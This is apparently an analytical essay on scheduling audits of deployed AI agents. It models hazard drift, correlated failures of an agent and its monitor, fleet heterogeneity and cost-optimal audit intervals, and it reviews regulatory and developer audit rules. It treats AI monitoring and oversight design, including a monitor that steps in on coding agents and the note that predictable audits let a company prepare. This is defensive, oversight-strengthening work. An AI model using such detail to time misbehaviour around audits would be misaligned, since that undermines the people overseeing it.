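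### A trend from one audit to the next

Suppose the refund agent mishandles 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% of the test conversations at four successive quarterly audits. The average is 2.5%, which was the agent's failure rate about midway between the second and third audits. If the rise continues, the next result will be 5%. If the rate rises by b from each audit to the next, an average of the last n audits is b(n + 1)/2 below the next result, so including older audits makes the error larger.

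Including older audits does reduce the noise, and whether to trust the trend depends on how many conversations each audit covers. With 300 conversations per audit, the results are 3, 6, 9 and 12 failures. If the agent's true rate had never changed, a slope this steep in either direction would appear in about one in 75 such records. A straight line through the four results predicts a 5% failure rate at the next audit, with a 95% interval from about 2.8% to 7.2%, entirely above the average. With only 100 conversations per audit, the counts would be 1, 2, 3 and 4, and chance alone would produce a slope that steep about 15% of the time. A shop with so little data might reasonably keep averaging, but it would be slow to notice a real rise.

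Incomplete resets produce trends of this kind. In the earlier example, the auditors roll back the agent's model every quarter, but nobody clears its notes. The agent has 0.057 expected failures in its first year and 0.129 in its second. An operator who used the first year's average to predict failures in the second would predict less than half the expected number.

### Safeguards that share an audit date

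Suppose the shop adds a monitor, a separate system that reads each proposed refund and blocks the suspicious ones. A wrong payment goes out only if the agent and the monitor are both faulty. Assume that each develops hidden faults independently at a rate of λ = 0.02 per month, and that auditors check and repair both on the same day every three months.

Each safeguard is faulty for a share of about λτ/2 of the time, or 3%. It is tempting to multiply the two averages, which gives λ²τ²/4, or 0.0009. But u months after the audit each safeguard is faulty with probability of about λu, so both are faulty with probability λ²u², and the average of that over the interval is

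(1/τ) ∫ λ²u² du = λ²τ²/3, with the integral running from 0 to τ.

This is 0.0012, a third higher. The faults are independent on any given day, but both safeguards are at their best just after an audit and at their worst just before the next one, so over the whole interval, the days when one is more likely to be faulty are also the days when the other is.

For n safeguards that must all fail, the true average is λⁿτⁿ/(n + 1) and the product of the averages is (λτ/2)ⁿ. The true figure is therefore larger by a factor of

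2ⁿ/(n + 1).

The 61508 Association derives this factor for safety equipment, together with the corresponding factors for audits spread evenly through the interval.

| Safeguards, all of which must fail | True average ÷ product of averages, same audit date | True average ÷ product of averages, staggered audits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 5.33 | 0.41 |

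An error of a third can change a decision. Process plants grade their safety functions by the average probability of failing when needed, with boundaries at powers of ten. Together, the agent and its monitor belong in the grade above 0.001, but multiplying their averages would put them in the better grade below it.

To see where the staggered figures come from, suppose auditors check the monitor halfway between two audits of the agent. At each audit one safeguard starts afresh and the other is already τ/2 old. Until the next audit, half an interval later, the chance that both are faulty is λu × λ(u + τ/2). The average of u² over this period is τ²/12 and the average of uτ/2 is τ²/8, so the average chance is

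λ²(τ²/12 + τ²/8) = 5λ²τ²/24.

When the refund agent and its monitor are audited on different dates, the average chance that both are faulty is 0.00075, which is 38% lower than with a shared date, for the same number of audits. The highest chance that both are faulty halves, from 0.0036 to 0.0018. Multiplying their separate average chances of being faulty now overestimates the average chance that both are faulty by a fifth.

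According to the 61508 Association, plants very rarely test the inputs of a safety function in rotation. But an AI agent and its monitor are separate pieces of software, and there is no obvious obstacle to auditing them six weeks apart.

A design with more safeguards can also be worse than one with fewer. If two of three monitors must agree to block a payment, two faulty monitors are enough to let it through. There are three possible pairs, so with a shared audit date the average chance of a failed vote is 3 × λ²τ²/3 = λ²τ². That is three times the figure for two monitors that can each block a payment alone. The 61508 Association explains that engineers accept this because voting causes fewer false alarms and lets them compare the devices.

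All these figures assume that the safeguards fail independently, which is doubtful if the agent and the monitor run on the same vendor's model. Suppose 5% of faults affect both at once. Shared faults alone would then leave both safeguards faulty for 0.05 × λτ/2, or 0.0015, of the time, which is more than the total from separate faults that happen to overlap. Staggered audits also help here, as long as auditors who find a fault in one safeguard immediately check the other. The auditors then find a shared fault after three weeks on average instead of six.

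### Why a matched repair rate stops working

A memoryless model with a repair rate of 2/τ gives the right average for a single safeguard, as shown earlier, but the wrong one for two safeguards with a shared audit date. If the safeguards are repaired independently, the model has both faulty for λ²τ²/4 of the time, which is 25% too low. If they are repaired at the same random moments, the time u since the last repair has an exponential distribution with mean τ/2, so the average of λ²u² is λ²τ²/2, which is 50% too high.

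MathPages' *Periodic and Continuous Repair Models*, from a website of mathematical notes, avoids this problem by using a different repair rate for each number of faults. The second safeguard tends to become faulty late in the interval, so less time remains until the audit than after the first fault. When faults are rare, the average wait for the audit is τ/2 after the first fault and τ/3 after the second. Setting the repair rate to 3/τ when both safeguards are faulty gives λ²τ²/3 again.

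Even this correction is approximate. Compared with exact results, its largest error is about 7% for a four-component system and 18% for a six-component one. Errors of that size appear only when λτ is close to 1, and λτ is 0.06 for the refund agent. A model with corrected rates would therefore estimate the shop's averages well.

### Fleets in which some systems are worse than others

So far the averages have been over time. A company with many agents will also average over the agents. Suppose 90% of its systems fail at a constant rate of 0.01 a year and the other 10% at 0.2 a year. The average rate is 0.029, which over ten years implies a failure probability of 1 − exp(−0.29), or 25%. The true probability for a randomly chosen system is

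0.9 × (1 − exp(−0.1)) + 0.1 × (1 − exp(−2)) = 17%.

The difference follows from Jensen's inequality. If a curve bends upwards, the average of its values at several points is at least its value at the average point. The survival probability exp(−x) is such a curve, so a fleet's average chance of survival is higher than its average hazard implies. When a bad system has two expected failures, much of that hazard comes from repeat failures, which don't raise the chance of at least one failure.

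The average rate therefore overstates the chance that a randomly chosen system fails, unless all the systems are alike. When cumulative hazards are small, the error is about half their variance. The error is small over one year in this fleet, where the average rate gives 2.9% and the true figure is 2.7%, but it grows over longer periods.

The average rate is correct for counting failures. If engineers return each system to service after a failure, a hundred systems will have an expected 29 failures in ten years, 20 of them in the ten bad systems. An insurer who pays for every failure needs this figure, while a customer worried about a single system needs the 17% probability that it fails at least once in that time.

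Multiplying the cost of a failure by the probability of at least one failure, instead of by the expected number of failures, underestimates the expected cost because it leaves out repeats. For a system with a constant failure rate, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) shows that the true expected cost is larger by a factor of m/(1 − exp(−m)), where m is the expected number of failures. The factor is 1.58 when m is 1. For the mixed fleet above, with 29 failures spread over 17 systems, it is 1.7.

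### Survivors that look safer

If the company retires each system at its first failure, the fleet will seem to improve because the worst systems drop out first. The hazard seems to fall in pooled data on AI tasks for the same reason. After ten years, on average, 81 of the 90 good systems are still running, but only one or two of the ten bad ones are. The average failure rate among the survivors has dropped from 0.029 to 0.013 a year.

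The size of this effect has a simple form. At any moment, the average hazard of the surviving systems changes at a rate equal to

(average rise in the individual hazards) − (variance of the individual hazards).

In the mixed fleet, the variance starts at 0.00325. The fleet's failure rate would therefore look level at first even if every system's hazard rose by 0.00325 a year, which is a third of a good system's hazard.

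*Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that this can badly mislead a standard analysis. The paper simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but varied in difficulty, then fitted a Weibull curve, in which an exponent of 1 means a constant hazard and a lower exponent means a falling one. The fitted exponent was 0.53, which wrongly implied a falling hazard. Hamilton had earlier found exponents between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models, which a mixture of constant hazards could also produce.

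Repeated observations of the same system can reveal a mixture of failure rates that is hidden in pooled data. In METR's data on AI agents, 83% of the sets of repeated runs at one task were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. The same check works for incident logs if systems return to service after failing. If all the systems in the fleet above had the average rate, 0.3% of them would fail three or more times in ten years, but with the actual mixture 3.2% do. A company that sees the same few agents fail repeatedly should stop quoting the fleet average for each of them.

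Auditors who concentrated on the ten bad systems would neglect half of the systems that fail within ten years, because the good ones are nine times as numerous. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) reports a related result from 89 days of observing a registry of tools that AI agents can call. Changes to the tools' descriptions were concentrated in part of the registry, yet an audit plan that ranked entries by how much they drifted still left too many out-of-date descriptions unchecked.

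### A rate that the whole fleet shares

In the mixed fleet, each system is good or bad independently of the others. Suppose instead that a hundred agents all run on one vendor's model, which has a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being bad. A randomly chosen agent still has a 17% chance of failing within ten years, and the expected number of agents that fail is still 17, but the failures are more clustered because the agents are either all good or all bad.

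With separate rates, the number of agents that fail will usually be between 10 and 25. With a shared rate, it will be about 10 if the model is good and about 86 if it is bad. The chance that more than half the fleet fails is 10% with a shared rate and practically zero with separate rates. Adding more agents would not change the 10% chance, because they would all depend on the same model.

Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version. They split each agent's harm into a part caused by a shock common to the whole fleet and a part specific to that agent. As the fleet grows, the agent-specific parts average out to a constant, but the common part does not change. In their simulation, the expected harm per agent was 0.35, but the average harm per agent in the worst outcomes levelled off at about 1.3 as the fleet grew. Without the common shock, the average in the worst outcomes fell towards 0.30. They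 chose these numbers to illustrate the mathematics, so the levels are not estimates for any real fleet.

They also simulated a single agent whose rate of harmful actions fluctuated at random. The probability of at least one harmful action was 0.412, whereas using the average rate would have given 0.423. By Jensen's inequality, using the average had to overstate this probability, here by less than 3%. The same fluctuation made very bad outcomes more likely. An analyst who replaces an uncertain rate with its average therefore slightly overestimates the chance that one agent will fail, but can greatly underestimate how many will fail together.

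### Use that grows as drift grows

A hazard per month assumes a steady amount of work. If the workload changes between audits, each day's hazard needs a weight in proportion to how much the agent is in use. Let w(u) be the volume of work u months after a reset, divided by its average over the interval. The average rate of failure is then

average of h(u) × w(u) = h̄ + covariance of h and w.

The covariance is positive if the shop uses the agent more as it drifts further. Nagaraj and Lee's formula for expected harm has the same structure. It multiplies the rate of harmful actions at each moment by the exposure at that moment, adds up these products, and multiplies the total by the average severity.

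Suppose the shop is cautious after each audit and gives the example system half its average volume, then raises the volume steadily to one and a half times the average by the next audit. The expected number of failures is 0.033 a year, 10% more than the plain average of 0.030. If the system instead handled the whole quarter's refunds in the last month, the expected number would be 0.042. If the shop cut the volume from one and a half times the average to half, it would be 0.027, so the plain average can be too high or too low. In the two cases where it is too low, staff rely on the system most when the last audit is oldest.

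Exposure also depends on how long each fault lasts. MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* gives an aviation example in which a hidden fault that leaves an aircraft one failure away from catastrophe arises seven times in the life of a fleet. The fleet makes 70 flights in that condition if each fault lasts ten flights before mechanics find it, but 70,000 if the inspection comes only every 10,000 flights. The risk is a thousand times as high in the second case, although faults arise at the same rate. A company that reports how often its agents develop faults but not how long those faults last leaves out the part of the risk that audits control.

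### Should a limit apply to the average or to the peak?

Even when the average is correct, a regulator must still decide whether a limit applies to the average hazard or the peak. Suppose the limit for the refund agent were 0.003 serious failures per month. The agent's average hazard, 0.0025, is within this limit, but its peak, 0.004, exceeds it. To bring the peak down to 0.003, the shop would have to audit every two months instead of every three.

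The main argument for the average is that it determines the expected harm, at least when use is steady. For a safeguard that has to respond when something goes wrong, Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, interpret the average both as the probability that the safeguard cannot respond when needed and as the share of each test interval for which it is out of action. These are equal as long as the events that require the safeguard are no more likely late in the interval than early.

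Averages also make unlike systems comparable. Aviation regulators use an "average probability per flight hour", which MathPages describes. The analyst treats an aircraft's life as a series of average flights and calculates the probability that a dangerous combination of faults is present on each one. A hidden fault carries over from flight to flight until an inspection removes it. The analyst then averages these probabilities over all the flights and divides by the length of a flight, so that one threshold, such as one in a billion per flight hour, can apply to both short-haul and long-haul aircraft.

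A limit on the peak hazard can increase the total harm. In the earlier variant of the example system, where each reset adds 0.003 expected failures, quarterly resets lead to 0.042 expected failures a year. A regulator who capped the hazard between resets at 0.002 would force the shop to reset the agent every month. This would halve the peak but raise the expected failures to 0.054 a year. A peak limit is also impossible to meet on a memoryless schedule, because the gaps between audits have no maximum length. With audits three months apart on average, the example system's hazard would be above 0.010 for 5% of the time.

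An average lets a long quiet period offset a short dangerous one, even though the people exposed during the dangerous period may not benefit from the quiet one. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, a 2026 draft from the UK's nuclear regulator, sets most of its numerical levels per year, including a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death from accidents for any individual. Three days at a hundred times that rate would use up only about four fifths of the yearly allowance. ONR accepts that periods of higher risk are sometimes unavoidable, but it expects operators to assess each one separately and not to justify it solely by "averaging risk over a longer period". Operators also should not rely on short duration alone, or change how often they do something simply to lower the annual figure. Inspectors should be wary when an operator keeps extending a period that was meant to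 be brief.

ONR exempts routine variation, such as plant start-up or maintenance, from this principle, although operators still have to understand that variation and show that their safety measures are adequate. Risk that climbs between quarterly audits and drops after each one is arguably routine in this sense. The principle would better fit periods when an agent has missed two audits or the vendor has withdrawn its approved version.

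Aviation has moved from relying on averages towards using both criteria. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, issued *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule for large aircraft, in response to accidents and incidents that came partly from hidden failures. Under the older rules, the FAA could certify an aircraft in which a hidden failure plus one further failure would be catastrophic. The FAA originally proposed requiring manufacturers to eliminate significant hidden failures or, where that was impractical, to keep the chance of such a failure between inspections to at most 1 in 1,000.

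The avionics maker Garmin objected that the number would apply no matter how many other failures it would take to cause an accident. Other manufacturers and regulators wanted the text to match the European rule, which has no such number. In response, the FAA moved the number into its guidance as one possible way to comply. The final rule still requires manufacturers to eliminate hidden failures where practical and otherwise to keep them as short as possible. It also adds a limit on catastrophes that result from two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The FAA's accompanying guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, still includes a calculation of average probability per flight hour.

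The limit of 1 in 1,000 would be strict for AI systems. The refund agent has a 5.8% chance of being faulty just before a quarterly audit. To keep that chance below 1 in 1,000, auditors would have to check it every day and a half.

The FAA also lets a manufacturer assume that a hidden failure has already happened and show that the aircraft still meets the other safety limits, instead of eliminating the failure or keeping it short. The shop could apply the same test by treating the refund agent as faulty from the first day, with a hazard of 0.051 per month, and relying on the monitor to block every serious mistake unless the monitor is faulty too. Just before the monitor's own quarterly audit, failures would get through at 0.051 × 0.058, or just under 0.003 per month. The shop would meet the regulator's limit even on its worst day without relying on audits of the agent, provided that no single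 fault can disable both the agent and the monitor.

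## Choosing how often to audit

A limit on the hazard sets the longest interval the shop may leave between audits, but the shop can choose a shorter one. Shortening the interval raises the cost of audits and lowers the expected cost of failures. Suppose one audit, including the reset, costs c = €1,000 and one serious failure costs K = €200,000.

### The cheapest interval

On a fixed schedule, the shop pays for one audit per interval, plus K for each of the H(τ) expected failures. The average cost per month is

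(c + K × H(τ)) / τ.

At its lowest point this curve has a slope of zero. The slope is (Kτh(τ) − K × H(τ) − c)/τ², so the best interval satisfies

τh(τ) − H(τ) = c/K.

For a hazard of a + bu, the left side equals bτ²/2, which gives

τ = √(2c/(bK)).

In the example system, c/K is 0.005 and b is 0.001, so the best interval is √10 ≈ 3.2 months. The background hazard a doesn't affect the best interval because it causes the same number of failures however often the shop resets the agent.

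| Months between audits | Audits, per year | Failures, per year | Total, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €12,000 | €3,600 | €15,600 |
| 2 | €6,000 | €4,800 | €10,800 |
| 3.2 | €3,790 | €6,200 | €9,990 |
| 6 | €2,000 | €9,600 | €11,600 |
| 12 | €1,000 | €16,800 | €17,800 |

Rearranging the condition gives K × h(τ) = (c + K × H(τ))/τ. The left side is the monthly cost of failures at the hazard just before a reset, and the right side is the average monthly cost of the whole schedule. The shop should therefore leave the agent running as long as the next day's failures are expected to cost less than the schedule's daily average. At 3.2 months both sides are about €830 a month.

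The total cost of audits and drift changes slowly near its minimum. If the shop's interval is r times the best one, the cost is (r + 1/r)/2 times its lowest value. An interval 20% too long adds less than 2%, and one twice or half as long as the best adds 25%. The exact shape of the drift has little effect on the best interval. The sudden-step model also gives 3.2 months, as does a version in which every failure prompts a full reset.

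The best interval changes more when audits miss faults. If each audit has a fresh 50% chance of finding a fault, the best interval falls to 1.8 months. If audits can only find half of all faults, however often they are repeated, the best interval is 4.5 months, because each audit prevents less harm for the same price.

### When a reset is never worth its price

If the hazard is constant at λ, then τh(τ) and H(τ) both equal λτ, so the left side of the condition is zero for every interval and cannot equal c/K, which is positive. A constant hazard therefore never justifies paying for a reset, however expensive failures are. If the hazard falls over time, the left side is negative and the case for a reset is even weaker.

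More generally, the left side grows at the rate τh′(τ), where h′ is the slope of the hazard, so it grows only while the hazard is rising. If the hazard levels off, the left side does too, and resets aren't worthwhile when c/K is above that maximum. For the sudden-step agent the maximum is 2.5, so resets are worthwhile unless a failure costs less than 40% as much as an audit.

This argument applies to resets, not tests. A shop that doesn't know its agent's constant hazard may still want to measure it, because the result could lead the shop to repair or stop using the agent.

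### Uncertain and irreversible losses

The shop will rarely know K. Because the expected cost is proportional to K, a shop that wants the lowest average cost should use the mean of K, which can be far from the typical value. Suppose 90% of failures cost €20,000 each, and the other 10% become widely shared frauds that cost €1.82 million each. The mean is €200,000 and the best interval is still 3.2 months. A shop that planned for the typical €20,000 failure would audit every ten months and pay an average of €15,600 a year instead of €9,990.

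Because the formula takes a square root, misjudging K by a factor of four puts the interval off by only a factor of two, which costs this shop about €1,900 a year. Misjudging K by a factor of a hundred puts the interval off by a factor of ten, which raises the combined cost of audits and drift to five times its minimum. The drift rate b appears in the formula only multiplied by K, so an error in b has the same effect. If fast drift also tends to produce expensive failures, the shop should average the product bK, because multiplying the separate averages would make the interval too long.

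If a failure would close the refund service for good, K has to include all the future earnings that would be lost. If those earnings are €1 million, K rises to €1.2 million and the best audit interval falls to 1.3 months. As the service nears its planned end, its remaining earnings shrink, so the interval can lengthen again.

People may refuse to put a price on the harm, for instance if a failure could kill someone, and limit its probability instead. To keep the example system's chance of a failure below 2% a year, the shop would have to reset it every 1.4 months. This still implies a price of about €1.07 million per failure, because 1.4 months is the cheapest interval at that price. No schedule could keep the chance below 1% a year, because the background hazard alone gives 1.2%, so the shop would have to use a safer agent or none at all to meet that limit.

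### An interval for a system that wanders

The example system drifts steadily upwards, whereas Zhang and Esposito derive an interval between evaluations for a system whose reliability wanders in no particular direction. In their model, an evaluation measures the system's current reliability without resetting anything, and engineers choose repairs based on that measurement. The disadvantage of waiting is that they act on an old estimate.

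How often to audit depends on c, the cost of an evaluation, and on two other quantities, q and κ. The variance q measures how much reliability changes in a week for reasons missing from the firm's own records. The weight κ is the weekly loss, in money, for each unit of variance in the firm's estimate. It equals half the cost of a failure, times the number of sessions per week, times φ″, the curvature of the failure rate introduced earlier.

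Let P₀ be the variance of the estimate just after an evaluation. After s weeks it has grown to P₀ + qs, so over an interval of τ weeks it averages P₀ + qτ/2. The cost per week is

c/τ + κ(P₀ + qτ/2),

and if P₀ barely depends on the interval, the cost is lowest at

τ = √(2c/(κq)).

This has the same form as the formula for steady drift, with κq in place of bK. Evaluations should be more frequent when movement is faster or mistakes are more serious, and less frequent when evaluations are more expensive.

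The formula holds P₀ fixed, but P₀ rises somewhat with the interval, so the true optimum is a little shorter. The formula also assumes that the loss from a wrong estimate grows with the square of the error, that κ stays constant as the system's reliability changes, and that engineers can make a repair of any size as soon as they know it is needed. Zhang and Esposito present the result as a rule for monitoring, not as a full solution of the firm's problem, in which repairs are costly and limited.

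They did not calculate a best interval for the interviewing agent, because they could not observe κ or the cost of a batch. But the formula can also be used in reverse, to find how much an error would have to cost for a given interval to be the cheapest. Reviewers' pay averaged $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 for each fortnightly batch. With their estimate of q, a fortnightly schedule is the cheapest only if a week spent acting on an estimate that is wrong by 0.2 standard deviations, the size of the largest release, costs the firm roughly $10,000. Given the uncertainty in q, the figure could be from $2,000 to $43,000. A manager at the firm could probably judge whether that cost is realistic, a check that most audit schedules don't allow.

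### No repair, no value

In Zhang and Esposito's model, as noted earlier, an evaluation is worth nothing if no repair can respond to it, because measuring the system's reliability does not change it. (The model leaves out one response, which is to withdraw the agent.)

This holds even if engineers make many repairs, as long as they set the repair schedule in advance. If the shop resets its agent every three months whatever the auditors find, the benefit comes entirely from the reset. The tests beforehand add nothing unless a bad result would change what the engineers do next.

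The value of a finding also depends on how much the engineers can fix. Zhang and Esposito imagine a system with two parts, exactly one of which has a fault that will cost 10 if it isn't repaired. Each repair costs 1. A firm that can afford only one repair gains 4 on average by guessing which part to fix and 9 by knowing, so the information is worth 5. A firm that can afford both repairs gains 8 by fixing both parts and 9 by fixing only the faulty one, so the information is worth only 1.

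At the recruitment firm, where most evaluations were not followed by a release, there seem to have been fewer repairs than findings. Zhang and Esposito checked whether changes to the code tended to follow evaluation results. Of 27 groups of changes, 63% came within a week after reviewers signed off scores, compared with 67% expected by chance. The test is weak, because in simulations where every change followed a finding, it detected the link only 37% of the time. Still, a firm in this position should probably speed up its repairs before it pays for more evaluations.

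### The verification half-life

A simpler rule ignores costs. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) divides the error an auditor can tolerate by the rate of drift and calls the result the verification's half-life. After that time the system may have changed by more than the tolerance, so the result is an expiry date rather than a time in which something halves.

Wang's formula concerns calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, rather than failures. For medical AI, a tolerance of 0.02 and a drift of 0.01 per month give an audit interval of two months. For financial trading, a tolerance of 0.01 and a drift of 0.1 per week give about 17 hours. Wang also lists six months for content moderation and 15 days for autonomous driving. All four intervals use assumed drift rates. Wang measured calibration on several benchmarks but not its drift in any of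 these fields, so the intervals illustrate the formula and give no guidance on when to audit a medical system.

Auditing a system with a short half-life also takes a lot of data. In Wang's analysis, checking calibration to within a tolerance δ takes about Lε/δ³ examples with known answers, where ε is the model's error rate and L limits how sharply the calibration gap can vary with confidence. With L = 1 and ε = 0.05, the medical system needs about 6,250 examples every two months, and the trading system needs 50,000 every 17 hours. Halving the tolerance halves the half-life and multiplies the examples per check by eight, so the auditor needs data 16 times as fast.

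For the refund agent, the same division gives the two-month interval found earlier for a peak limit of 0.003 per month. The rule suits cases where the limit is fixed and the trend is steady. It doesn't suit a system that changes in steps, because one vendor update can use up the whole tolerance at once. It also doesn't suit a system that drifts randomly, because the expected change then grows with the square root of time. Doubling the tolerance for such a system quadruples the time available, which is the logic behind Zhang and Esposito's five-week horizon.

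### Audits after a change

The audits considered so far follow a schedule. Auditors could instead audit the system whenever somebody changes it. If every harmful change were visible, this approach would be hard to improve on, since auditors would find each fault as soon as it appeared and would never audit an unchanged system.

Some changes are silent, though. Suppose the shop learns of changes to its agent at random times, five months apart on average, and audits the agent after each one. Those audits immediately catch faults caused by the visible changes, but a silent fault goes undetected until the next visible change, five months later on average. If the shop instead audits every five months, every fault goes undetected for two and a half months on average. Auditing after changes is therefore better only if more than half of the harmful changes are visible. If exactly half are, the refund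 agent has about 0.041 expected failures a year under either schedule.

The interviewing agent would have done badly on this test, because most of the movement in its scores happened between logged releases. Some triggers would also have been false alarms. For example, an audit prompted by the vendor's public launch of a new model on 23 April 2026 would have found nothing new. The firm's production system was using an earlier version by name, and the scores moved by only 0.02 standard deviations around that date.

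Better records and automatic tracking of a vendor's model, like the hourly queries that Chauvin and colleagues used, make some silent changes visible. But a change log won't show that the agent now serves different customers or that its notes have slowly filled with bad precedents, so catching this kind of gradual drift still requires scheduled audits. If a sudden change happens the day after a scheduled audit, the schedule won't catch it until the next one. Scheduled audits can also miss a short episode completely, as quarterly audits would probably have missed the five days of GPT-4o's sycophancy.

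Auditing after visible changes allows longer gaps between calendar audits. If half of the refund agent's drift comes from visible changes and the shop audits after each of them, calendar audits need to cover only the silent half. The best interval between calendar audits then lengthens from 3.2 months to at least 4.5.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a stricter version, in which an audit's conclusion lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapses or drops to a lower grade when one of them changes. Information security and aviation already have similar rules. Deciding which changes count is difficult because, as the proposal acknowledges, there is no agreed threshold for how much an AI system can change before it needs a new certificate. Financial auditors do have thresholds for what is material.

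### Audits after trouble

An adaptive schedule shortens the interval after a bad result and lengthens it after a good one. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents one for AI agents that fix software bugs. A second model, the monitor, inspects the agent's work after a set number of steps. If the work is sound or has only small lapses, the monitor offers advice and waits a little longer before the next inspection, up to a maximum. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, the monitor discards the agent's next step, makes it try again, and returns to the shortest interval.

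The team decided to adapt the interval after a trial with fixed intervals showed that frequent inspection helped mainly on tasks the agent would otherwise fail. They ran an agent without a monitor on 300 tasks, and it solved 145. They then added inspections every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps. On the tasks the agent had already solved, the interval made little difference, and the success rate never fell below 88%. Of the 155 tasks it had failed, the agent solved 24% with inspections every 3 steps but only 14% with inspections every 15.

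With the adaptive schedule, one agent solved 76 more tasks than it had without a monitor and another solved 47 more. Those gains come from the monitor's advice as well as its timing. The paper also tested another monitor that steps in only when the agent's actions match a known bad pattern. In 35 of the 152 tasks that failed under this monitor, it never stepped in, because the agent edited the wrong part of the code, wrote faulty logic or fixed only half the bug without matching any of those patterns. Any schedule that waits for signs of trouble can miss faults like these.

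The approach may not carry over from schedules measured in steps to ones measured in months. Adapting the schedule helps only if problems now make later problems more likely. Suppose half of a company's agents drift at 0.0002 per month and the other half at 0.0018, keeping the average at 0.001. If the company knew which were which, it would audit the slow drifters every 7.1 months and the fast ones every 2.4, and would spend 11% less on audits and drift than if it audited every agent every 3.2 months. That is the most an adaptive schedule could save here, and the company would first have to learn which agents drift quickly. Learning this would be slow, because quarterly audits of the refund agent would find a fault only about once in four years, whereas a coding agent can pass many inspections in an hour.

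Lengthening the interval after clean audits can increase the expected number of failures. Suppose the shop starts with a three-month interval, adds a month after every clean audit up to a maximum of six, and goes back to three when it finds a fault. Around nine audits in ten are clean, so the agent spends most of its time on the six-month interval, where it has 0.048 expected failures a year instead of 0.030. If faults arrive at a constant rate, a clean audit is not evidence that the next fault is further away.

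### What the rules require

Laws on advanced AI mostly set dates for reviewing documents. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks them to assess their safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. It also asks them to update the risk report for each of their most capable models at least every six months, except for models that have not changed. A developer that deliberately changes a model enough to undermine its report must update the report before releasing the change. The exception for unchanged models relies on the developer knowing whether a model's behaviour has changed.

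*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* explains that the code also requires developers to assign responsibility for assessing how well they manage systemic risk and to report the results to the board or a similar body. Developers can decide who does the work.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to review their published safety frameworks at least once a year and to publish a report before or when they release a new or substantially modified model. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a yearly review of safety protocols. Neither law covers a shop that only runs a refund agent, and a yearly review of a framework does not test or reset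 a deployed system.

### What developers have committed to

Developers' frameworks come closer to tying the audit interval to how much a system has changed. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (2024) aimed for evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the computing power and efficiency behind a model, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2024) called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Version 3 (February 2026) introduced risk reports every three to six months.

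The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses events to determine when assessments are needed. It requires a new assessment for new frontier models and for deployment changes that make an earlier assessment no longer applicable.

The triggers based on compute were meant to catch new dangerous abilities. Because compute measures what a developer puts into a model, these triggers would not respond to a change in users or to a deployed agent's growing memory. A fourfold increase in compute may change a model's behaviour a great deal or very little, and neither company published a measured relationship between compute and changes in behaviour.

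### What researchers have proposed

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes more frequent checks for things that change faster. Auditors would look closely at governance, safety culture and security once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and incidents would each prompt a review, and software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as a model's responses, its configuration and the way people use it. The formulas follow the same reasoning, but the proposal contains no drift rates, so its intervals are a matter of judgement.

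Besides the annual baseline for high-risk areas, the internal-audit paper gives the profession's usual intervals of one to two years for moderate risks and two to three for low ones. It recommends half-yearly or quarterly audits after serious incidents or for the most dangerous areas, rapid reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens, and automated auditing alongside these. It also gives qualitative ratings of how quickly assurance goes out of date, which is fast for tests of models, slower for the systems around them, and slowest for governance. The nearest thing to a measured rate is a figure from the research group Epoch AI that major models came out roughly every 110 days, or about three between annual audits.

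The paper is more specific about the limits on frequency. An audit takes up the time of the auditors and of the engineers and safety staff who answer questions and find documents. The term c in the formula should include all of this, and a company that counts only the auditors' fee will choose too short an interval.

### Assessors who stay

In late 2026 two developers gave outside assessors standing access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR would have access similar to employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire the following month in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though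 OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Standing access removes the wait for an appointment, so assessors can follow up a suspicion the same day. But a fault still lasts until somebody examines the behaviour in question, and six people cannot examine everything at once. These assessors also work inside the developers, so they might notice that a vendor's new model gives money away too readily, but they will not see what the refund agent has written in its notes.

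### Has anyone measured the drift first?

None of these laws, frameworks or proposals derives its audit interval from a measured rate of drift. Zhang and Esposito measure a rate but don't have the costs, and Wang gives a formula but assumes the rates. The others set their intervals as round lengths of time or multiples of compute.

Choosing a round interval, such as a year, still implies a ratio between the cost of a failure and the cost of an audit. If a system drifts like the example system and each audit ends in a full reset, yearly audits are the cheapest choice only when a failure costs about 14 times as much as an audit. For quarterly audits the ratio is about 220, and for monthly audits about 2,000. *Frontier AI Auditing* very roughly estimates that an audit at the lowest of its four assurance levels would cost $300,000 to $600,000. At that price, yearly audits would be the cheapest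 choice only if a failure cost about $4 million to $8 million, which is small compared with the cost of the disasters such audits are meant to prevent.

For a failure that costs $1 billion and an audit at the next level up, which might cost $1 million or more, the formula gives an interval of about six weeks. The proposal's time estimate for such an audit is several months. The formula assumes audits take no time, so it can't be followed literally here, and a developer facing losses on that scale would need quicker and cheaper checks between full audits.

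## The case for auditing at random times

Memoryless resets lead to twice as many drift failures as planned resets at the same average interval, so they are worthwhile only if each costs at most half as much. That calculation leaves out that random audits may give a truer picture of how a system usually behaves, and may give a company less chance to prepare because it cannot predict them.

### What random audits measure

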